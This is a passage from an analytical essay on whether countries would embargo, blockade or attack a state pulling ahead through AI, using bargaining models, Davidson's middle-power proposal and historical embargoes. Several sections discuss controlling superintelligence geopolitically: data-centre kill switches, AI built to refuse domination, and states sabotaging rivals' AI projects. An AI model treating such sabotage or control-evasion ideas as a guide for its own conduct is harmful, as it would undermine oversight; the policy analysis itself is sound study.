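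So governments' weak resolve over tariffs or chip machines doesn't settle how they would respond to a country that was about to leave them all behind. But every cabinet recognises an invasion or a demand for territory as a danger, while astonishing growth figures might not frighten ministers in the same way, particularly if their own economies were doing well. The threat to Greenland also lasted only five days, so European governments never had to bear the harm they had said they would accept. Even during the threat, the diplomat quoted in The Parliament Magazine counted the Netherlands, itself facing the tariff, among the countries sceptical of using the Anti-Coercion Instrument.

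## Would the threat end in a bargain instead?

Trump dropped his Greenland tariffs within five days, before the dispute had hurt either side. A threatened embargo on a country that leads in AI could end the same way, because both sides would lose more from an embargo than from a deal.

Suppose an embargo would cost the leader 30 and the outside states 5, and slowing the leader down is worth 15 to the outside states. They would come out 10 ahead, so they would go through with it. But the leader would pay up to 30 to avoid the embargo, and the outside states should accept anything above 10 to call it off. At a price of 20, each side is 10 better off than under the embargo. Instead of cash, the leader could offer cheap access to its best AI, shares in its AI companies, or a guarantee not to use its strength against the states that supply it.

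Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because fighting is costly and risky, there should usually be a settlement that both governments prefer to war. Rational governments might still fail to reach one for two main reasons. One side may know something it can't convincingly tell the other, or it may be unable to bind itself to keep the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to the period before one country builds superintelligence, and puts more weight on the second.

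Private knowledge helped cause the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia turned down repeated Japanese offers of compromise because its leaders were sure they would win. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, but it couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to fight. An AI leader could have similar trouble. It would know how many spare parts it had stored and how close its AI was to replacing a foreign machine. But it would claim to be ready for an embargo whether or not it was, so outside states might not believe it until they had tried one.

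### Chips in return for access

In a 2026 post for Forethought, Davidson sets out a bargain for "middle powers", by which he mainly means Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, but he thinks China could get there first or win the industrial race that follows, so the United States needs its allies. They would keep supplying it with chips and supporting it abroad. In return, their companies would get the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the American military's.

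Davidson suggests several ways to make that access harder to withdraw. Middle powers could host secure data centres for American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, which would also strengthen those companies in disputes with the US government. They could use American AI so widely that cutting them off would cost its makers a lot of money. They could also buy large stakes in those companies once they are listed. He advises against trying to build rival models, because he doubts middle powers could catch up.

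If the United States refused middle powers access, they would turn to China and sell it their chips and chipmaking machines instead. Davidson admits that politicians would not consider this today, but he includes it because he sees no other alternative to depending on American goodwill.

That threat would be hard to carry out. The United States could withhold the light source that ASML's EUV machines need. Taiwan would be supplying the country that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for protection. The threat would also weaken if China fell far behind, because Chinese AI would then be a poor substitute. If Chinese AI pulled ahead instead, China could break its promises to middle powers as easily as the United States could. Middle powers could still refuse to supply the United States without supplying China, but that would again be an embargo.

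Davidson also worries that the United States might break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed foreign chips. He suggests installing kill switches in American data centres, so that allies could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access to its AI. He credits this idea to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation. A related idea is to build the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

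All this may fail to keep middle powers strong, so the plan has a second stage, in which they would first ask for a pause in AI development. Davidson thinks the United States might refuse, and a pause would only delay superintelligence anyway. They would then demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help crush them. The United States could still outgrow every other country. Citizens of those countries could be very rich by today's standards and live free of American interference, but their governments would have little influence in the world.

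On the optimistic view, the United States would give up very little, since conquering its allies isn't an important American goal. In return, its allies would cooperate and have no reason to attack its data centres. But Davidson also says the guarantee would need "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". It would bind the United States only if the government couldn't get round it by retraining the AI, building another one, changing the law or sending the army to destroy the computers. Inspecting how a company trained the AI wouldn't show whether it could, because inspectors would have to judge who would win if the government fought its own AI.

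He thinks people would realistically hand over control gradually, with no clear point of no return. Middle powers would lose leverage as this happened, so he wants them to start pressing now. They could ask to see the rules that govern powerful AI in the US government, and argue for military AI that obeys international law.

Davidson, who lives in Britain and says this biases him, is also unsure whether the plan would be good for the world. Several strong democracies would be safer than one if American politics went wrong. But more independent powers could make wars and reckless AI races more likely, and the misuse of biological weapons harder to stop. Alerting governments to superintelligence might also speed up its arrival.

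### One deal or many?

A reader of the Forethought post asked whether middle powers would remain a bloc if computing power were unevenly spread among them, or make their own deals with the United States. They would have strong reasons to make separate deals.

Suppose five states threaten an embargo that needs at least four of them to work. Bargaining together, they could get 50 from the leader, or 10 each. The leader instead offers 11 to each of the first two states that sign a separate deal, which is more than they would get in the group. The remaining three can't make an embargo work, so the leader doesn't have to offer them anything and pays 22 instead of 50.

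The leader could probably offer even less. A state that turns down a separate offer gets 10 only if the group holds together. If it expects two others to sign, it would get nothing by refusing, so it should accept 1. The coalition can dissolve this way before anyone has proposed an embargo, while the leader gives up little by promising AI access and its growth still looks like an ordinary boom.

A state that controls a chokepoint is in a better bargaining position. The Netherlands can bargain well by itself, because no other country's consent can replace its own. A group that includes the Netherlands could ask for far more than one without it, but the Dutch need a group least.

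Countries would carry out many of Davidson's measures alone. A country that hosts a data centre would want the guaranteed access for itself. Norway could use its sovereign wealth fund to buy a large stake in an AI company, but Portugal has no fund of that size. Countries that secured their own access would have less reason to join the others in demanding limits on superintelligence, so the first stage of the plan could weaken the second.

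The five states could try to prevent this by insisting that the leader offer all of them whatever it offers one. Five separate deals at 11 each would then cost the leader 55, more than it would pay the group. But the leader would have no reason to accept such a clause, and a state leaving the group could ignore it.

### Promises that the leader will outgrow

Even a united bloc would have to judge whether the leader would keep its word. The leader can pay generously while it needs foreign machines, but nothing obliges it to keep paying once it can make them itself. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to an expensive conflict but know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state dominated.

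Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this makes a deal impossible. A rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 each year. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys a share d of the prize, both in the year of the fight and in every later year. The declining state would win with probability p if it fought now and p′ if it fought next year or later. It values next year at δ times this year. Fighting now is therefore worth

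p(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

to the declining state. The most it can get by waiting is

1 + δp′(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

The 1 is the entire prize for this year, since the rising state can't hand over more than that at once. From next year, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then. The declining state does better by acting now if

(1 − d)(p − δp′) > 1 − δ

In this version, as in Fearon's, the rising state sets the terms. In Powell's own example of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, even after it has become weaker. The declining state can then keep everything the rising state couldn't win by fighting, and the right-hand side becomes 1 − δ(1 − d), which leaves more room for a deal.

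The table uses p = 0.5, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. Fighting now is then worth 4 to the declining state.

| Chance of winning later (p′) | Best result of waiting if the rising state sets later terms | Best result of waiting if the declining state sets them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The declining state should take a deal if p′ is 0.45 and fight if p′ is 0.1, whoever sets the terms later. At 0.1, it should fight even if the rising state offers it everything for a year. Between those values, the answer depends on who sets the later terms. An AI leader that had outgrown everyone would presumably set them, and a deal would then fail if p′ were below about 0.42.

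The deal fails in this model because power shifts too far in a single period for the rising state to make up the declining state's loss, even though neither state misjudges the other or is especially greedy. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German and Austrian leaders worried in 1914 that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where its support for the Slavs threatened to break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but the promise wasn't worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it.

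### An embargo instead of a war

Powell shows that the same reasoning explains coups and civil wars. It applies whenever a state or group can accept losses now to secure a share of what comes later. It applies to an embargo if the embargo has a reasonable chance of keeping the leading country from dominating the outside states.

In the earlier worked example, an embargo could succeed only if it started within 20 months. Suppose its chance of success falls steadily from 0.5 to zero over that time, and it costs as much as the fighting in the table. After a year the chance is 0.2, as in the middle row. The outside states should impose the embargo at once if they expect the leader to set the terms later, but a deal is still possible if they expect to set the terms themselves.

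These figures need adjusting for two reasons. An embargo may destroy less than a war, so the two sides would save less by avoiding it, which leaves less room for a deal. But an embargo also secures less than a military victory, because its members would have to maintain it for at least 40 months and any of them could leave. If they thought it had less than a one-in-eight chance of working from the start, they would do better to accept the whole prize for one year, even if they expected to get nothing afterwards.

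Powell discusses a model of Fearon's that is closer to the sale of chips and machines. In it, each concession makes the side that receives it stronger and able to demand more. Fearon found that the two sides never fight as long as each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. The side making the demands always asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving in and fighting.

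Outside states could behave the same way with an AI leader. They would keep selling because no single shipment seemed worth an embargo, until they had no leverage left. So the absence of an embargo wouldn't mean they had struck a good bargain.

A sudden jump in the leader's strength could still lead to a fight. When the state making the concessions has the bargaining power, a single concession is sure to cause a fight if it changes the chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when d is 0.2. Selling the leader the last machine it needed to build its own chip factories might change the chance by that much.

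A state leading in AI that wanted to avoid an embargo could try to keep other states strong enough to defend the deal later. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away some sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. The leading state could hand over copies of its AI models or build its new robot factories abroad.

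Davidson's kill switches have the same purpose. In the example where p′ falls to 0.1, the switches would have to raise p′ above 0.42. That would be hard to do with devices in the leader's own data centres, where its engineers and AI could look for ways to disable them.

The leader could also agree to grow more slowly to avoid an embargo. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large shifts in power often result from a state's choice to arm, so rivals can deter that choice by threatening preventive war. The threat works only if rivals can see what the state is doing. Outside states could threaten an embargo in the same way if they could check how much computing power and industry the leader was adding.

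### Could the leader prove its restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. Although they are concerned with preventive war, a state considering an embargo might want the same assurance. It would help if that state mainly feared domination, but not if it objected to being outgrown, because the leading country could show restraint and still grow as fast as it liked.

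A country can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of these costly signals. Their examples of sunk and installment costs come from countries showing they are willing to fight.

| Signal | When the country pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Lost reputation after breaking a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
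| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

Sunk and installment costs can't show restraint by themselves. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and dominating the world would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would pay up to 110, because it would also keep its chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore pay any sum the restrained one would, so other states couldn't tell them apart by what they paid.

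Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising, because they can make breaking the promise unprofitable. But in this example the penalty would have to be at least 100. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. American voters might not punish their government for breaking a promise to foreigners, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it.

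The government that makes the promise may also not be the one that has to keep it. An election can replace it, or its leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Denmark's closest ally, the United States, has already demanded Greenland, which is Danish territory.

In the model, a state that would lose c by acting now and V by being dominated holds back only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no more than c/V. A government that values its independence at ten years of output and expects a preventive war to cost five would accept a risk of up to 50%. If it could instead impose an embargo that cost half a year's output and worked half the time, it would accept a risk of no more than 10%. An assurance strong enough to prevent a war could therefore be too weak to prevent an embargo.

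Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States wouldn't need the chips back to benefit from them, so the host could keep them as security indefinitely. But the United States might recover the chips by force, and it would have to keep adding more as its economy grew for their loss to remain serious. Another proposal would automatically lock or destroy key American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. The nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

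Foreclosure guarantees would go further and make domination impossible. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed to dominate other countries or that refused to use them, as in the second stage of Davidson's plan. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Other countries would also have to verify that the United States had no secret models and that a harmless model wouldn't help to build a dangerous successor. Even if they could verify both, ordinary research with AI might produce weapons that didn't need AI to work.

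Patell and Guest also propose smaller steps that the United States could take sooner. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI should behave, and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. They doubt any single measure would be enough, but think several together might be. Similar promises from China would probably be harder to believe, because it has no independent legislature to hold its leaders to them.

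Reassurance is easier when the other side isn't sure there is a danger. A government may doubt that AI can give any country the power to dominate the rest, that the United States will get that power, or that it would use it. Suppose a government gives each of these a 50% chance, so the combined danger is 12.5%. If it will accept 10%, the United States can reassure it by persuading it that the chance of aggression is 35% instead of 50%, which lowers the danger to just under 9%. If the government were certain that the power was possible and that the United States would get it, the chance of aggression would have to fall to 10%. Reassurance is also easier if the government expects to catch up eventually, because the United States would have to keep a promise not to use its power only until then.

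As the leader's economy grew, these doubts would fade and other countries' safety would depend much more on what the leader wanted. Promises of restraint would be easiest to believe early on, when few governments would see a need to ask for them.

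## When does an embargo lead to blockade or war?

If the two sides can't reach a bargain they both trust and the outside states impose an embargo, either side may turn to force. The outside states may send warships if the leader still gets what it needs through third countries. The leader may seize supplies or attack if it expects to run short. Both have happened in past embargoes, although most end without either.

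### When goods get through

After its colony Rhodesia declared independence under a white minority government, Britain banned oil sales to it. Tankers could still unload at Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique with a pipeline to Rhodesia. In April 1966 the UN Security Council authorised Britain to stop them by force, and the Royal Navy patrolled off Beira for nine years. Oil kept arriving through another Mozambican port and through South Africa. Britain wasn't willing to blockade South Africa, so the patrol didn't lead to war or cut off the oil.

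The embargo on Iraq was much tighter. The Security Council banned trade with Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and authorised navies to stop ships less than three weeks later. Few goods were getting through, but the American government and its allies doubted that shortages would drive Iraq out of Kuwait soon enough. They began bombing in January 1991, five months into the embargo. States may go to war even when their embargo is working if they think it will take too long to achieve their aim.

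Napoleon went to war with Russia after it left the Continental System, his embargo on Britain. In mid-December 1810 he annexed the German North Sea coast to stop smuggling. That included Oldenburg, whose duke was the father-in-law of Tsar Alexander's sister. At the end of the month Alexander reopened his ports and stopped enforcing the embargo. Both emperors armed through 1811, and Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812. They were also quarrelling over Poland, so trade wasn't the only cause. But Napoleon could reach Russia with his army, which he couldn't do with Britain. A coalition that didn't dare confront an AI leader might similarly turn on weaker countries that kept trading with the leader.

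The Dutch government can block exports of EUV machines, so the outside states wouldn't need a blockade to withhold them. They might need one to cut off oil or copper, which dozens of countries sell. A narrow embargo is therefore less likely to lead to a clash at sea than a broad one.

Blockading the United States would be nearly impossible because it has two long coasts, land borders with Canada and Mexico, and the world's strongest navy. China is more exposed, since it imports most of its oil by sea and the American navy could stop tankers far from the Chinese coast. But China would still have its coal, its solar power, and pipelines from Russia and Central Asia, so a blockade might take longer to hurt it than the outside states could safely wait.

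### What the law allows

A government may generally stop its own firms from trading with another country. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the American embargo on Nicaragua didn't break the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it did break a treaty between the two countries.

Unlike an embargo, a blockade uses armed force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. UN General Assembly Resolution 3314, adopted in 1974, lists a blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces as an example of aggression. The resolution doesn't bind governments, and the Security Council can decide that a particular act isn't aggression. Still, a blockaded country that fired on the ships would have a serious claim to self-defence, which it would not have if it attacked a country that had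 merely stopped selling to it.

The Security Council can authorise a blockade, as it did off Beira, but the United States and China would each veto one against itself, so the outside states would have to claim self-defence. Under the treaty that Amadori and his co-authors propose for middle powers, members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them invoke self-defence in extreme cases. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty similarly argues that self-defence may require acting before anyone has built superintelligence.

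Both drafts rest on the belief that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their argument is much weaker if the danger is that a country will become too rich. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but few would accept a strike made because economic growth might make a neighbour dangerous in three years.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, praises the middle-power proposal for its honesty about what it would take to coerce a superpower. But in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* he sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. If he is right, members of the treaty would soon reach its harshest penalties and have to use force or admit they had been bluffing.

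### Tankers in 2025 and 2026

The United States had restricted Venezuelan oil sales since 2019, but tankers that hid their identity kept carrying the oil, mostly to China. In December 2025 American forces seized two tankers, and President Trump announced a blockade of all sanctioned tankers going to or from Venezuela. On 3 January 2026, less than four weeks after the first seizure, the United States attacked Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Sanctions evasion was only one reason for the escalation, since American forces had been building up in the Caribbean for months and attacking boats that they said carried drugs.

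European governments have been more careful with Russia. When Estonia tried to stop an unflagged tanker in May 2025, Russia sent a fighter jet into Estonian airspace, and the ship sailed on. French forces boarded another tanker that autumn over doubts about its flag, but let it go within days. In both cases the Europeans relied on the rules about ships without a valid nationality, and stopping such ships is a much smaller step than blockading Russian ports.

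Venezuela had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it, which probably explains much of the difference, though not all of it. In January 2026 the United States also seized a tanker in the North Atlantic that had switched to the Russian flag during the pursuit. Russia protested but didn't fight. A nuclear-armed country may tolerate the loss of one ship, but that is weak evidence about how it would respond to losing most of its imports.

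### What the target expects

An embargo can also lead its target to attack. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade makes war more or less likely. Liberals argue that countries which trade a lot have more to lose from war. Realists answer that dependence makes a country vulnerable, so it may fight to control what it needs. Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the two views in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). As Snyder (2015) explains in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Copeland thinks dependence favours peace while a state expects trade to continue, and war if it expects to be cut off.

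A simplified version of the argument gives the value of staying at peace as

πB − (1 − π)C

Here π is the state's estimate of the chance that trade will continue, B is what it gains if trade continues, and C is what it loses if trade stops. The state fights if it expects war to leave it better off than this expected value. The table uses invented figures, in which trade is worth 5 and war would leave the state with a loss of 5.

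| Loss if trade stops (C) | The state fights if its estimate of π is below |
|---|---|
| 5 | it never fights |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 40 | 78% |

A state that would suffer badly from a cut-off may therefore fight even while it thinks trade will probably continue. So even threatening an embargo can be dangerous, because it lowers π before anyone withholds anything.

Copeland examined forty periods of great-power history and found that trade played a moderate to strong part in thirty of them, according to a review in Responsible Statecraft. His cases centre on great-power crises and wars, so that share is weak evidence of how often an embargo leads to war. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024), who also study wars over economic dependence, acknowledge that such wars may be infrequent. Their examples are Japan's attacks of 1941 and the British attack that opened the Second Opium War in 1856.

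### Japan in 1941

Japan is the standard example of Copeland's theory. It had been fighting in China since 1937, largely on American oil. According to CIMSEC, a naval affairs website, Japan imported more than 90% of its oil, and 85% of those imports came from the United States. Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”* gives the American share as about 80%. Japan had seen the danger and imported more oil than it used, buying 37.1 million barrels in 1940, up from 30.6 million in 1939.

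The dates below come partly from Defense Media Network, Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) and EBSCO, a reference publisher.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1940 | The United States ends its trade treaty with Japan |
| 17 June 1941 | Japan fails to get more oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia |
| 2 July | Japan's leaders decide to expand southwards, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States |
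| 26 July | The United States freezes Japanese assets after Japan moves into southern Indochina; Britain and the Dutch East Indies follow |
| 1 August | The United States announces an oil embargo |
| 5 November | Japan's leaders agree to go to war in early December if talks fail |
| 7 December | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |

Japan lost nearly 90% of its imported oil. American investigators later estimated that it had about 43 million barrels in storage when the war began, less than a year and a half of imports at the 1939 rate. The navy warned that by late 1942 or early 1943 it would no longer be able to support its forces in the Pacific, according to *From Dialogue to War*, from the history blog Friar Musings. Every month of talks used up oil that Japan would need if the talks failed.

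The nearest replacement oil was in the Dutch East Indies. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor mainly to keep it from interfering with the conquest of Southeast Asia. The National Interest's *To Get Oil for Its Empire* puts American national income at seventeen times Japan's, while other estimates put it nearer five times. Few Japanese leaders expected to win a long war, but they thought waiting would leave Japan unable to fight at all.

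Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended to stop all oil sales to Japan. The freeze meant that Japan needed a licence to pay for anything in dollars. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Dean Acheson, a State Department official, refused those licences while Roosevelt was away, and Roosevelt let the refusals stand because he didn't want to look like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and part of a longer policy. If the first account is right, officials can turn a warning into a complete cut-off without their government deciding to.

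The theory fits Japan well, but the embargo doesn't fully explain the war. Japan's leaders had already accepted the risk of war on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze. They already expected trouble with supplies, which is consistent with Copeland. But they also wanted an empire in China, and could probably have regained American oil by giving up that empire. The embargo forced them to choose between the two within a few months.

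### The oil embargo of 1973–74

Arab oil producers cut their output in October 1973 and banned sales to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of supporting Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled by January. The producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974, and the embargo did not lead to war.

The American government did consider force. In December 1973 British intelligence officials thought that the United States might seize oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi if the embargo dragged on. Their assessment, which became public thirty years later, followed a warning from the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, to the British ambassador.

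In Copeland's terms, it made sense for the United States to wait because its C, the harm from losing trade, was much smaller than Japan's, and its π, the expected likelihood of future trade, stayed high. The United States produced nearly two thirds of the oil it used, and its direct purchases from the Arab producers covered only about a twentieth. Oil companies also sent it more oil from elsewhere, which spread the shortage across all importing countries. π stayed high because the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was negotiating the withdrawal of Israeli forces, and Saudi Arabia wanted American protection and customers in the long run.

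Japan in 1941 could end its embargo only by giving up its conquests, whereas the United States in 1974 could end one by helping to arrange a ceasefire line. An AI leader would be closer to Japan's position if the outside states objected to its growth itself, because it could then end the embargo only by growing more slowly, which it might see as surrender. The outside states could make war less likely by naming conditions the leader could accept, such as inspections or a shared limit on computing power. That would raise π, though it would bring back the problem of whether anyone would keep the deal.

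### What could an AI leader seize?

An embargoed country might gain from conquest if it were short of copper or uranium, but if it were short of advanced machines, it would mostly destroy what it wanted. Japan could replace American oil by capturing oilfields. An army that captured a factory making EUV machines would get a building full of half-finished machines unless it also had ASML's suppliers and engineers. TSMC's factories would also run down without foreign chemicals, spare parts and servicing.

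The embargoed country could still use force in other ways. It might threaten a supplier to make it sell, or attack a rival that was catching up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) look at three ways AI could lead to preventive war, a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, and rate the chance of war as low overall. But they think a country that already had a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) would be more likely to start a war to keep its monopoly than its rivals would be to start one to prevent it.

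An embargo could strengthen that motive. In the worked example, the outside states catch up forty months after a costless embargo begins, so the leader would know from the first day that its superiority was temporary.

Without an embargo, the leader would have strong reason to avoid war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in the standard models, including Powell's and Fearon's, rising states avoid war because their position improves with each year without one. But Germany and Japan went to war in the 1930s and 1940s although both had been rising. A rising state has less reason to wait if others can stop its rise, as an embargo is meant to do.

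The leader's stockpiles would matter too. Suppose it has enough spare parts for a year. If its AI can design and build replacements in nine months, it can outlast the embargo. If replacements take three years, it faces Japan's problem of running out of supplies first. Even the leader might not know how long replacements would take.

### Would other states attack first?

Some writers expect outside states to use force much earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that great powers would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival. As IAPS restates it, they predict that countries would stop one another by force, using cyberattacks or even bombing. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope the threat would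 deter such bids.

If that prediction is right, an embargo might be only a brief first step. But a project to build superintelligence is a more definite target than a fast-growing economy. A government could at least imagine disabling the project, whereas disabling the whole economy of the United States or China would take a very large war.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, rejects even the narrower claim. It argues that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that governments would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Governments would also lack an obvious threshold for imposing an embargo, but they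 could lift one imposed by mistake.

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, collected five views on these dangers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon, whose work on bargaining came up earlier, argues there, much as Winter-Levy does, that economic growth wouldn't help a country take territory from a nuclear-armed adversary. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He thinks conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

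If the leading country had nuclear weapons and outside states sent warships to stop its trade, the outcome would depend on which side was willing to run the greater risk. The leading country would be defending its supplies, and the outside states would believe they were defending their independence. Both might accept a high risk, so Fearon's auction is less reassuring about a blockade than about an attempt to conquer a nuclear power.

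Nuclear weapons also give an outside state less reason to start a fight over growth. In his Forethought post, Davidson advises middle powers to keep a nuclear force that can survive a first strike, because it would give them bargaining power. Of the countries he has in mind, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons.

Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. A government might attack because it wrongly expects a rival to escape nuclear retaliation, or do nothing because it wrongly dismisses the danger. He also notes that the Chinese government might not want to stop American AI. It could let American companies make the discoveries, copy them, and try to put them to better use. That strategy makes sense only if China expects to keep up, so American measures to prevent copying could make it less attractive.

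In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also find it hard to imagine either superpower starting a war over seemingly harmless research. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not work anyway. But they think a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

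*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and rival governments understand this, they have a reason to attack before it is ready. The danger goes away only if they don't notice, if the project stays secret, or if they think they can win the race themselves. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the paper doesn't show that they are true, and Fearon rejects the assumption that the first country would gain a decisive advantage.

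Most of these writers discuss two nuclear superpowers. The small country with a long head start that Kokotajlo discusses would be in much more danger if it had no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally. Its neighbours could blockade or invade it at little risk, so they might not rely on an embargo for long. It would also have the strongest reason to hide its progress or find a protector.

### How much time is there between embargo and force?

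Outside states could use an embargo instead of force. It gives frightened governments a response they can reverse, and it gives both sides time to bargain. Scher and colleagues intend sanctions to work this way, as a step members would take before anything harsher. But imposing an embargo also commits governments, to some extent, to going further if it fails. A cabinet that has told voters the leading country threatens their independence, and has made them poorer to stop it, can't easily announce a year later that the embargo failed and nothing more needs doing.

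Which side runs out of time first depends on whether the embargo works. If it does, the leader's stocks and its lead both shrink, so it has reason to use force soon. If it doesn't, the leader keeps pulling ahead, and the outside states have to act soon or lose the chance. In 1941 the embargoed country, Japan, was the one running out of time. In the AI case it could be either side, and the two might disagree about which.

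Faster growth leaves outside states less time to find out whether their embargo is working. In the main version of the worked example, they have to start an effective embargo within 20 months. If they started after a year and needed six months of trade data to see that goods were leaking through third countries, they would have two months to stop the leaks by force before even a complete embargo came too late. If both economies grew at a fifth of that speed, the outside states would have nearly seven years.

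Two months is less time than any of these governments took. Japan's leaders had over four months between the freeze and Pearl Harbor, and the coalition against Iraq had five between the trade ban and the bombing. Assembling a fleet and persuading neutral countries to accept searches of their ships would take weeks, even if everyone agreed that a blockade was needed. Governments that foresaw this might threaten a blockade when they announced the embargo, which would make the leader expect a blockade or war from the start.

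The other states might also decide it was too late and give up. That seems at least as likely as war if the leader has nuclear weapons. Under Powell's condition, a declining state has little reason to start a war that could destroy its own cities. Much of the danger would come from smaller steps that neither side expected to lead to war, such as boarding a tanker or freezing a bank account.

### A crisis over Taiwan

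A dispute over AI-driven growth could lead to war over Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there and China claims the island. If the United States led in that growth, China could cut off a large part of the American chip supply by blockading Taiwan, without Dutch or Japanese help. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so its factories might soon lose power in a blockade.

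China might describe the operation as customs enforcement in its own territory, but most other governments would call it a blockade. Resolution 3314's definition of aggression applies whether or not states recognise each other, so China couldn't avoid it by denying that Taiwan is a state.

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would slow the United States but not stop it. If chips last five years, as assumed earlier, the United States would still have two thirds of its chips after twenty months, and TSMC's Arizona factory would keep producing more if it could get supplies from abroad. That would give the United States time to respond with force. It has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but losing Taiwan's chips would give it another reason to do so. China would therefore be risking nuclear war only to slow the United States down.

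A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would also drive away potential partners. China's best chance of a wide embargo on the United States depends on appearing less threatening than the United States does. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands might worry about American growth, but they would worry more about a Chinese blockade, which would also cut them off from Taiwanese chips.

If China were the country growing explosively, an attack on Taiwan would make it easier for other states to agree on an embargo. Governments that had hesitated might impose one within weeks, as they did against Russia in 2022. China would know this, so it would have a good reason not to attack while it was growing quickly. An embargo already in place would weaken that reason, because China would have less trade left to lose.

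A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI. Mueller expects that either superpower might then attack the other's AI industry, to weaken it or to force concessions. Data centres are already military targets, as Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. In a war over Taiwan, the two superpowers would immediately stop most of their trade with each other, even if neither had worried about being outgrown.
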